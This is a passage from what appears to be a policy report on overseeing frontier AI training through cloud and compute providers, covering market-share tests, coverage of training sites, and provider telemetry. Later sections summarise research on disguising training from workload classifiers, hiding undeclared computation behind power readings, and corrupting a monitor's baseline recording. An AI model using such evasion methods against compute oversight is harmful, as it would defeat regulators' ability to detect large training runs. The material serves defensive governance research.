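Provider A has 60,000 H100s and rents out 80% of them at $3 an hour. Provider B has 30,000 B200s, a newer and faster chip, and rents out all of them at $4. Provider C has 10,000 H100s and rents out all of them at $2. Over the past year, A and B each signed contracts for another 10,000 chips, and C signed contracts for another 80,000.

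| What the authority counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Installed total processing performance (TPP) | 43% | 49% | 7% |
| Chip-hours sold | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Chips in new contracts | 10% | 10% | 80% |

A 50% threshold selects A by revenue and by chip-hours, C by new contracts, and no provider by installed TPP. The chip-hours measure counts an hour on an H100 the same as an hour on a B200, which has more than twice the TPP. If the authority weighted each hour by the chip's TPP, A's share would fall to 38% and B's would rise to 54%, so B would be designated instead of A by this measure, even though B had rented out no more machines.

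Revenue is practical to measure because companies already keep audited accounts, and it matters directly to an authority trying to prove market power. But a provider can increase its revenue share by raising prices, or reduce it by giving its largest customer a discount, while hosting the same training runs.

A revenue test can select the wrong kind of firm. Anthropic, for example, has the same 2% share of cloud sales as CoreWeave but rents almost all its compute.

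Installed TPP is harder to manipulate because an inspector can count the chips. It also limits the size of the training run the provider could host. But it includes idle chips and chips the owner uses itself. Chip-hours measure actual use, but only the provider has the records, and the total is the same whether one customer uses 50,000 chips or 5,000 customers use ten each.

Measuring share by new contracts gives the earliest warning. SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic would have shown up at once, before a full quarter of revenue appeared in SpaceX's accounts. But a provider that has rented out every chip until 2029 may sign no new contracts this year, which would make its share zero. Announced deals also often state a maximum. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon was for "up to" 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026).

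For AI oversight, installed TPP is probably the best basis for the list, with new contracts used to trigger reviews of it. An authority that had to defend a finding of market power in court would still need revenue data.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

On 14 November 2026 JPMorgan published a report by Michael Cembalest on competition in AI chips. He estimated that Nvidia accounted for 39% of future computing agreements with leading AI developers, down from more than 80% in 2023–25, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. A week after the original, Exame reported that a revised version had lowered the figure to 28%. The correction alone would have moved Nvidia from above a 30% threshold to below it.

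The drop from over 80% to 28% compares two different measures, so it does not show a fall in market share. Cembalest's figure for the past, 83% in the version Exame describes, is a share of revenue from chips already sold. The 28% is a share of announced electrical capacity for projects due to start operating in 2026 or later. Companies may never build some of that capacity, and two chips that use the same amount of power can do very different amounts of work.

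The revised figures are detailed enough to calculate an HHI. Nvidia accounts for 12.11 gigawatts, custom chips made with Broadcom for 10, AMD for 8, Amazon's Trainium for 7, Google's TPUs for 6 and Cerebras for 0.75. The index is about 2,060, which the American guidelines would class as highly concentrated, although no supplier has 30%. The market would therefore fail a legal test that required both concentration and a firm with a share over 30%.

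Small changes in the assumptions would alter that result. If developers built only half of the AMD capacity, Nvidia's share would rise to just over 30%. If the authority credited TPUs to Broadcom, which makes them with Google, Broadcom would have a 36% share and overtake Nvidia.

The estimate is still a useful warning that today's leader may not supply most of the next round of data centres. Cembalest also described an unnamed AI developer that, with help from its own AI, could now adapt its models to AMD chips in three days instead of six to twelve months. This is one anonymous account, but if other developers can do the same, they could switch away from Nvidia much faster than the European Commission's 2019 evidence on GPUs suggests.

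Rankings of cloud providers can change quickly too. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to the top ten in two years. SpaceX launched its cloud service in 2026 and was in the top ten by the third quarter, as TelecomTV reported. A list drawn up in 2024 with British-style five-year designations could have stayed in force until 2029 without including either firm.

Traditional cloud customers switch providers much less often, and the CMA found that fewer than 1% do so each year. AWS still lost three percentage points of worldwide share in the year to the third quarter of 2026, because growing demand, much of it for AI, went disproportionately to other companies.

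AWS's quarterly revenue rose by 39%, or about $13 billion, but its share fell because the market grew by 55%. A firm that fell below a share threshold in this way would leave the list with more hardware than when it joined. A developer could then train a larger model there than before, while the provider had fewer duties. A share threshold has this flaw in any fast-growing market, and more frequent reviews would only remove the firm sooner.

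An annual review would suit AI compute better than one every three or five years, as long as a very large new contract triggered an earlier check. Quarterly reviews would be more up to date, but a firm might be designated and released before it had hired the staff to carry out its duties.

### Missing data and borderline firms

Authorities often have to build their own figures. In its 2023 *Cloud services market study annexes*, Ofcom estimated British cloud shares from revenue up to 2022. A similar delay would matter far more for AI. Synergy estimated in mid-2026 that cloud services for generative AI were growing by 165% a year. At that rate, a provider with 20% of the market would have under 8% a year later if its sales stayed level.

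Chip ownership is uncertain too. Epoch AI relies mainly on estimates from 2024 to divide AMD's chips among their buyers. It also assigns every TPU to Google, an assumption that has become weaker since Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in April 2026 that it would supply TPUs to selected customers for their own data centres.

Chip sales also affect market shares based on revenue. Google Cloud's revenue of $30.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 includes TPU systems sold to other data centre operators. Dividing that revenue by the size of the cloud market gives Google an 18% share, but Synergy put its share of cloud services at 16%. An authority with a 17% threshold would have to decide whether selling a chip counts as providing compute.

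A regulator with legal powers could fill most of these gaps by requiring every large provider to report how many chips it has, how many it rents out and its AI revenue. It would need the same data from firms it did not expect to designate, because calculating any firm's share requires the market total. A law that places its main duties on two or three companies must therefore also impose a small reporting duty on many more.

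Even with better data, firms near the threshold could move on and off the list from quarter to quarter. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) gives AWS a 28% share. A 27% threshold would put AWS on the list that quarter and take it off the next, when its share was 26%. The regulator could use an average over several quarters, or set a lower threshold for leaving than for joining. If firms joined at 27% and left only after a full year below 22%, AWS would have stayed on the list.

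Such a rule treats two similar firms differently. If a rival rose to 26% just as AWS fell to the same share, AWS would keep its duties and the rival would have none, so customers who wanted fewer questions would have a reason to switch to the rival. The law could limit this effect by letting the regulator designate any firm within a few points of the threshold after hearing its objections, but this would give up some of the speed and certainty that make numerical thresholds attractive.

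## Whether the selected providers host the training that matters

A cloud company can lead the rental market while most frontier training happens elsewhere, because several of the largest developers use their own chips. To judge a list of designated providers, a regulator needs a measure that counts training wherever it takes place:

Coverage = large-scale training compute hosted by designated providers ÷ all large-scale training compute

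The total includes self-supply, even if the authority left self-supply out of the market when it calculated shares.

### An invented example

Suppose developers use 100 units of training compute in a year. Five developers own 10 units each and rent out none. Two cloud firms rent out 20 units each, and ten small providers rent out 1 unit each.

The rental market is then 50 units. Each cloud firm has 40% of it and each small provider has 2%, so the HHI is 2 × 40² + 10 × 2² = 3,240. That is far above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, and both cloud firms pass a 30% share test. Designating them covers 80% of rented training but only 40% of all training.

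If the authority counts self-supply, the market grows to 100 units and the HHI falls to 2 × 20² + 5 × 10² + 10 × 1² = 1,310. The two cloud firms now have 20% each, so a 30% threshold selects nobody and coverage drops to zero, although every training run is still on the same machines. The wider market reflects more accurately where training happens, but using it produces a worse list of providers. Lowering the threshold to 10% would select seven firms and cover 90% of training, but a 10% share is very weak evidence of market power.

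A customer that wants to avoid scrutiny will look for a provider without oversight duties, so coverage does not measure the chance of finding a hidden training run. Developers can also divide training among providers or sites, so a designated provider may host only part of a run.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

No public source records where all large training runs take place, so outsiders have to start with estimates of who has the chips. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation took three months, about 16 million were running. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used about 6.13 million, or 38% of those running. The rest probably served recommendation systems, smaller developers, image generators and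 many other users.

A large owner may therefore host less frontier training than its fleet suggests. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, three-quarters of them in its own TPUs. About 3.4 million were running. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Google DeepMind used 46% of those, though that share could easily be wrong by a third in either direction.

Alphabet's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes running Gemini for business customers, but Google DeepMind's research and training appear to be mainly in the other half. Under a law that covers only designated services, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does, a regulator could designate Google Cloud and still have no authority over the training of Gemini.

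It isn't always clear who owns a data centre. Outside investors or developers jointly own some of SpaceXAI's sites and will jointly own Hyperion, a site that Meta is building, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A law that assigned duties by legal title could place them on an investment vehicle instead of the company that runs the machines. It would be safer to assign them to whoever controls access to the chips.

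A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that AWS and Azure, the two services that the European Commission proposed to designate, supplied less than 48% of the five developers' compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.93 million of the five developers' 6.13 million H100-equivalents, or 48%, but AWS and Azure did not supply all of it. OpenAI also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google.

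Estimates for individual data centres give a lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon had about 680,000 H100-equivalents at two sites for Anthropic, and Microsoft had about 730,000 at three sites used by OpenAI. Together, these sites had 23% of the five developers' compute. Excluding Microsoft's own use of two of its sites would lower the figure, and including any sites missing from the data would raise it.

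Both percentages are based on all the developers' computing. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to run models and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, it used most of its research compute for experiments, not final training runs. Coverage of the final runs alone could be much higher or lower than 23–48%, depending on which sites hosted them.

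### Where the largest developers train

By late 2026, developers were using much larger sites. The table shows five of the largest. The estimates for Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and those for Abilene and New Carlisle come from its *AI data centers updates* (2026).

| Site | H100-equivalents | Who owns the chips | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,112,000 (August) | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
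| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 (November) | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Project Rainier) | 818,000 (October) | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 760,000 (May) | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 740,000 (projected for June) | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Designating Amazon and Microsoft would cover 35% of the compute at these sites. Oracle and SpaceX own 48% of it, although together they had only 7% of cloud sales in the third quarter of 2026. A developer may use a large site mainly to serve customers rather than for training. But these five owners are an obvious place for a regulator to start when looking for who could host a very large training run, and a test based on cloud sales would identify only two of them.

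OpenAI relied on Microsoft early on but has since added suppliers, signing with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic uses an Amazon data centre in Mississippi as well as Project Rainier and the SpaceX sites, and it also planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. If a developer moves its training from rented machines to its own, coverage falls even if the designated providers' market shares stay the same.

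Google spreads its compute more widely. In June, Epoch AI listed 17 Google sites, some still under construction, and none had more than about 310,000 H100-equivalents. A test based on single sites could therefore understate Google's capacity.

Meta trains mainly on its own chips, but in 2025 it agreed to rent computing capacity from Google, CoreWeave, Nebius and reportedly Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that little or none of this capacity was available to Meta by the end of that year. SpaceXAI trains mainly at Colossus 2 and used Oracle's cloud at least through 2024.

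Much less is known about Chinese developers. Alibaba owns and uses a site at Zhangbei with about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In October Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner at another site in Inner Mongolia from VNET, the data-centre operator, to ByteDance, but marked the change as speculative.

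Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats this as a claim to be tested. Chinese companies also use data centres abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing has told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, so a map of sites inside China could miss some of their most capable machines.

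The American data are incomplete too. In September 2026 Epoch AI's site data covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Researchers find sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, which reveal huge campuses more easily than small data centres. The missing 56% may include few sites as large as Colossus 2 but many large enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### Neoclouds and resellers

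A neocloud with a small market share can still host a lot of training for a few customers. Lake Mariner, a site in New York State, grew at the end of October from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents. In June, Epoch AI listed Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, as the site's users and Fluidstack, a neocloud, as the owner of its chips.

Those chips are Google TPUs, which Epoch AI's separate ownership estimates assign entirely to Google. A regulator that designated Google might believe it had covered Lake Mariner when Fluidstack controlled the machines, or it might count the same chips under both companies. The regulator would have to check the contracts to learn who can see the customer's account and switch off its access.

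CoreWeave sells to other clouds as well as developers. In the first quarter of 2026, its two largest customers provided 45% and 20% of its revenue. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively. Microsoft can use the chips it rents from CoreWeave for its own work or rent them to its customers. If it rents them out, CoreWeave may not know who is training a model on them. Microsoft knows the developer but does not own the hardware.

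A law could deal with this by basing each company's duties on what it knows. The company that signs the contract with the final user would check that user's identity, and the company that runs the chips would report how many it had supplied to the reseller. A shared contract number would let the regulator match the two reports and count the compute only once. If only Microsoft were designated, the regulator would learn about the final customer but could not check Microsoft's figures against CoreWeave's.

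### Landlords that supply only building and power

A data centre may be named after the company that owns the building rather than the one that owns the chips. QTS, for example, is a data-centre developer. Epoch AI listed no chip owner for QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, until 30 October 2026, when it named Meta as the owner and user and marked both as speculative. At Crusoe's planned expansion in Abilene, Microsoft will own the chips, even though Crusoe rents out its own chips elsewhere.

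The largest gap in the June data was DayOne Nusajaya, a site in Malaysia with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Colossus 1. Epoch AI named neither the owner of the chips nor their user. DayOne builds and operates data centres, so designating it might not fill the gap.

Landlords could still help with little effort, because they know which company signed each lease and how much power it ordered. They could be required to tell the regulator whenever a tenant ordered, say, 50 megawatts for AI chips, and they wouldn't need to inspect the tenant's work. The regulator could then ask the tenant about its computing. These notices could also help it find chip owners that had failed to register, including self-suppliers with no cloud customers.

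### Providers outside the regulator's reach

Most of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, so an American regulator would have far better coverage than a European one. The only EU site in the June data was at Sines, Portugal, where Nscale had installed about 32,000 H100-equivalents for Microsoft, less than 3% of the compute at Colossus 2. Without direct access to the main training sites, the EU could still require information about models sold in Europe, but that would be closer to regulating developers.

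American authority also has limits. The United States can impose obligations on Oracle, which had about 84,000 H100-equivalents at Batam, Indonesia, because Oracle is an American company. The United States has less control over G42, which will own the chips at a site that OpenAI plans to use in the United Arab Emirates, and would have to rely on conditions attached to its chip exports. Epoch AI's June data projected 250,000 H100-equivalents at that site by December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028.

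American officials have neither option for data centres that Chinese companies run on Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using compute without a know-your-customer scheme or something similar. Such a scheme could reveal Chinese customers of foreign data centres, but not training at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

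Heim and colleagues conclude that oversight through compute providers needs to be adopted by several countries, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. If a developer moves a training run from a designated provider in Texas to an unregulated one abroad, American officials can no longer monitor it. The designated provider may still keep its market share by renting the idle machines to someone else.

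### Duties on self-suppliers

The most direct way to raise coverage is to give self-suppliers duties too. The table shows how many firms each rule would bind in the earlier invented example.

| Rule | Firms with duties | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30% of the rental market | 2 | 40% |
| At least 30% of a market that includes self-supply | 0 | 0% |
| At least 30% of the rental market, or at least 10 units of capacity | 7 | 90% |
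| At least 1 unit of capacity | 17 | 100% |

Adding the five self-suppliers raises coverage by 50 percentage points. Adding the ten small providers as well raises it by only 10 more, so on these figures, a regulator with few inspectors should begin with the self-suppliers.

When a company supplies its own computing, its reports are not an independent check, so the regulator could inspect the company's chip records itself or require an outside auditor to compare them with the training the company declared. This would cost more than receiving reports from a cloud company, but it would cover a large share of frontier computing that a rental-market test leaves out.

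The duty would also need to apply at sites that a provider both rents out and uses itself. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor all use Colossus 2, so a rule limited to rentals could cover Anthropic's work there but exempt SpaceXAI's own training. If SpaceX stopped renting and used the whole site itself, the rule would no longer cover any of it.

A regulator that imposed duties on Meta and Google would have to distinguish frontier models from other large systems. Meta trains its recommendation models on thousands of chips, and these models use a large share of its compute. The regulator could exempt such systems, as the November 2026 US export rule does for certain commercial recommenders, but it would then have to check that the exempt machines were not being used to train something else.

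### A capacity test beside the share test

A capacity test would select some self-suppliers and some providers with small market shares. A law might designate any firm that has 30% of the rental market or runs a site with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. Requiring both conditions, rather than either one, could only shorten the list.

According to Epoch AI's data, nine named companies had each passed 100,000 H100-equivalents at a single site by the end of May 2026: Alibaba, Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI. The unnamed chip owner or owners at DayOne Nusajaya might add to that total. An American regulator could designate most of these companies, and there are few enough of them to supervise closely.

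Halving the threshold to about 50,500, roughly the level in the 2023 US executive order, would have added no named company in the June data but would have added Huawei by November. The order also required networking faster than 100 gigabits a second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A networking condition would exclude some large collections of loosely connected chips that are poorly suited to a single training run.

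The regulator should measure computing capacity, not electrical power. New Carlisle had the most power of any site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, compared with 946 at Colossus 2. But Colossus 2 had about 36% more computing capacity because its chips perform more computation per watt. A power threshold would favour companies with newer chips, which could host larger training runs before reaching the threshold.

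Public estimates of computing capacity are too rough for borderline cases. Between 1 and 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising the mix of chips it believed was there. A regulator would need the company's own chip counts and the power to check them.

A fixed threshold would also cover more and more companies. In September 2024, the largest site had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and two years later Colossus 2 had 11 times as many. The law could instead set the threshold at 10% of the largest site, but then, as with a share threshold, a company could lose its duties because a competitor had grown. It would be better to raise the threshold only after judging that models trained at the old level no longer needed this kind of oversight.

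The share test may add little to a good capacity test. In the invented example, both cloud firms would be designated for their capacity alone. The share test would also designate a company that rented out many small clusters but had no large one. That company could be important for running finished models, but designating it would bring little frontier training under oversight.

### Pooling reports from several providers

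Anthropic has at least five suppliers, counting Fluidstack, so no single provider has a complete record of Anthropic's computing. Ansari identifies such gaps as the main weakness of provider records, which cover only each provider's own customers and omit computing that developers do on their own premises.

A regulator could combine the providers' reports. Providers would all identify customers and their ultimate owners in the same way, and report the chip-hours supplied, the type of chip and the dates. The regulator would then add up the compute for each owner, counting it only once where a reseller and its supplier had both reported it. Providers would not have to exchange customer lists, which avoids the antitrust problem that Egan and Heim identified.

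Pooling would make the reports more useful but would not by itself raise coverage. If the two designated cloud firms in the invented example pooled their data, the regulator would still have reports on only 40 of the 100 units. The reporting threshold would also have to be lower than the threshold for investigating a developer, because several modest reports on one developer could add up to a large total. The lower threshold would bring in many ordinary customers, but the regulator could delete their records after confirming that each customer's total use across providers was small.

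Regulators in different countries could pool reports too, but they would have to agree on what to share and how to protect it. If OpenAI trained in both Texas and the United Arab Emirates, the American regulator could require a report from Oracle. It would get G42's report only if the Emirati government required one and agreed to pass it on, or if G42 had agreed to report in return for American chips.

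## What providers can see and report about a training run

Without opening a customer's files, a provider can work out how much computing it supplied and can often tell whether the customer is training a model or running an existing one. It cannot tell from this information what the model is for or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. A training-run report should separate the provider's measurements from the customer's statements, because a regulator could otherwise mistake an unchecked claim for something the provider had confirmed.

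### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that a provider could play in overseeing AI:

- Securing: it protects customers' models and data from theft, with guards, firewalls and up-to-date firmware.
- Record keeping: it stores information about who its customers are and how much computing they use.
- Verifying: it actively checks a customer's identity, or checks that the customer's work matches what the customer declared.
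- Enforcing: it slows, limits or cuts off service to a customer that breaks the rules.

They treat keeping records and reporting to the government as separate matters. A provider could keep records for years and hand them over only in response to a warrant, or a law could require it to report every large training run without being asked.

Record keeping is the easiest role, since providers need most of the information for billing. A provider can also close an account easily because it controls the hardware. Blocking a particular model is harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to know which model was running. On security, Heim and colleagues judged that a careful provider and customer could together keep out most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

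### What providers already know

| Information | What the provider can learn from it | Whether the customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting the chips | Yes, much of it |
| Chips allocated and hours billed | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Network traffic between servers | Which machines are working together, and in what pattern | Yes, but the work slows down |
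| Power use | Roughly how hard the machines are working | Yes, at a substantial cost |
| Activity inside the chips | How fully the customer uses the processors and memory | Yes, but the work slows down |
| Code, data and training settings | What the customer is building | Providers do not normally inspect these |

Heim and colleagues interviewed six large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. These companies often already collected data on networks, power and chip activity to understand their customers' work and improve their services.

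A frontier training run should stand out in the data a provider can see. It keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns. Little traffic goes to or from the internet, whereas a chatbot service receives requests from outside all day.

### From chip-hours to the size of a run

A provider can estimate the size of a training run with one multiplication:

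Operations = number of chips × time in seconds × rated speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved

Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100-class chips, each rated at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and achieves 40% of that speed. Together, the chips perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second (100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4), so they take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The provider would bill the customer for about 69 million chip-hours.

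The provider knows from its own records how many chips the customer used and for how long. The chips' rated speed depends on the number format the customer's software uses, and the fraction of that speed achieved depends on the software's efficiency. The same 69 million chip-hours could therefore represent runs of very different sizes.

| Fraction of rated speed achieved | Operations with 16-bit numbers | Operations with 8-bit numbers |
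|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 100% (the upper limit) | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

From the bill alone, the provider can be sure only that the customer performed no more than 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even specialists can get this calculation wrong. Heim and colleagues illustrate the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of rated speed, but that comes to about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A provider should report the chip-hours along with its estimate and the assumptions behind it, so that officials can redo the calculation.

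A provider can narrow its estimate of the computation used by measuring how busy the chips are or how much data they move. But the total will still include failed attempts, small experiments and any finished models that the customer ran on the same machines. If a quarter of the 69 million chip-hours went on experiments, the main run would be 0.75 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, below the threshold. Network records can help separate the main run from other work, since two groups of servers that never exchanged data were probably not training the same model.

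Ansari rates billing records as ready to use now. A tamper-proof counter of operations inside each chip would be more exact, but he cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to install it widely enough. The H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and a customer with enough control of the machine could interfere with them.

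### Why a power meter cannot replace the bill

It is difficult for an inspector to calculate the amount of computing from the electricity used, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work an operator could hide behind a normal-looking power reading.

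Suppose an operator declares work that fills half of a machine's capacity. Work of this kind might use anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation, so the inspector has to accept any total in that range. The operator does the declared work at 1.0 units per operation and uses the remaining 0.4 for hidden operations in a format that needs only 0.5 units each. It can then hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, of the machine's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, as it does here.

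Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity on Nvidia A100 chips. The worst case under their formula was 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because they measured capacity in the declared number format, and hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as declared 16-bit work. If the 41% also held for the 100,000 H100s above, an operator could hide about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days, as many as in the whole reportable run.

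The inspector can do much better with more access. Repeating the declared work under known conditions cut the hidden share to 5.9% in the most favourable case. A meter alone can still support cruder checks, such as whether a site that claims to have 10,000 chips is drawing enough electricity for 100,000.

### Telling training from running a model

When a finished model answers a question, the chips send data through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and an optimiser update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and the update causes a brief dip in power use.

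Heim and colleagues could cite only indirect evidence that providers could tell training from use. The best-known figure in that evidence, 95% accuracy, came from classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model, not training from use, in a set of over 3,000 jobs. Researchers tested the question directly in 2026.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. They recorded nine standard readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which contains code or data. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of other work.

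A 3.1% false-positive rate, though low for a research project, is high for automatic reports to a government. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs that were not training and ten that were, the classifier would wrongly flag about 31 and correctly flag nearly all of the ten, so about three-quarters of the alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues suggest a more careful procedure. The provider first lists which of its clusters are large enough for frontier training. Customers who want to use one of these clusters declare what they will use it for, the provider checks this with the classifier, and its staff follow up any mismatch before anyone tells the regulator.

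Customers might also disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. Its accuracy averaged 92.2% against a family of disguise that was new to it. The worst result was 43%, against an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the classifier and mixed small amounts of training into ordinary use. When the researchers spread disguised training over several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it.

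In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier trained only on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which hid small updates among ordinary requests. Adding a rule to detect the optimiser's power dip raised this to at least 98%. The fourth disguise changes only a small part of a model, so it suits adapting an existing model better than building a frontier model from scratch.

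The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising the nature of the work slowed training by 28–69%. If the 29-day run above were slowed as much, it would need roughly 97 to 226 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. The customer would therefore receive a much larger bill, which the provider could notice.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a check that needs no examples of training. An inspector records the chip's supply current while it does the work the operator has declared, such as answering questions or sitting idle, and then flags any later current that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 with a small model, the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second windows when the model was generating text and 0.1% when the chip was idle. When run continuously for a day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training,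 typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The method depends on an accurate first recording. If the inspector forgets to record the idle chip, the mistake is obvious because alarms sound almost constantly. But the inspector may notice nothing if the operator slips some training into the first recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the check missed all the hidden training in one of his test runs.

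None of these researchers tested a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight connected chips, and the other two studies used one. Network traffic might make training on thousands of chips easier to recognise, but more chips would also produce more false alarms. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. A provider would have to combine the signals from many chips before alerting anyone, and the error rate of such a system is unknown.

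### Managed services and bare-metal contracts

How much a provider can measure depends on who controls the software. In a managed service, the provider runs a layer of software between the hardware and the customer's programs. In a bare-metal contract, the customer gets the servers without that layer and is responsible for all the software on them.

| Evidence | Managed service | Bare-metal contract |
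|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated and hours billed | In the provider's records | In the provider's records |
| Traffic between servers | The provider can measure it | The provider can measure it, because it still controls the network |
| Power use | The provider can measure it | The provider can measure it outside the servers |
| Activity inside the chips | The provider can collect it | The customer controls the readings and could falsify them |
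| Code and data | The provider does not normally inspect them | The provider does not normally inspect them |

The 98.2% result assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. That is reasonable for a managed service, where the customer controls only its own programs, but not for bare metal. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

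Monfared and colleagues tested a way to measure a chip's activity without trusting the chip or the computer. An inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. A chip that is busy with something else takes longer, and some puzzles occupy the same matrix-multiplying circuits that AI models use. They present the results as indicators of activity, not proof. Some of the puzzles use a lot of power, and a developer would probably object to puzzles that interrupted a 100,000-chip run.

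An external current probe looks more practical for bare metal. Its main drawback, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, is that it requires physical access, which a provider already has to the machines in its own building. A law could require large bare-metal contracts to permit such probes. If the developer owns the machines, the regulator would have to install and guard the probes itself.

Physical measurements are less intrusive than reading a customer's code, but they can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered a model's design, and even its parameters, from physical signals. The provider could reduce this risk by keeping the raw recordings and sending the regulator only the result. It could also record less, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well when they kept one reading in every 256.

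### What only the customer can state

A provider cannot learn from meter readings why a customer is training a model, what data it uses, which earlier model it started from or how it will test the result. The provider can therefore be unsure which threshold applies. About 100 H100s could reach the 2023 US order's lower threshold for biological data, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, in 29 days. Many ordinary customers rent that many chips, and the provider cannot tell which of them are working with biological data.

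Customers may eventually be able to prove some of these facts without revealing the rest. The H100 and some recent processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce a signed statement about the code that ran there. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use one to prove that it ran a particular safety test while keeping the model secret, though they note that nobody has fully validated this in commercial use. Monfared and colleagues are more sceptical, citing researchers who broke Nvidia's version cheaply. Nvidia itself excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats it claims to resist.

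Until such proofs are reliable, a regulator should hold the customer, not the provider, responsible for these statements.

### A minimum training-run report

A short form could cover both kinds of information.

| Field | Who supplies it | Can the provider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and ultimate owner | Customer, with documents | Mostly, through KYC checks |
| Site, type of chip and number of chips | Provider | Yes |
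| Start and end of access, and chip-hours used | Provider | Yes |
| Upper limit on total operations | Provider | Yes, from the chip-hours and rated speed |
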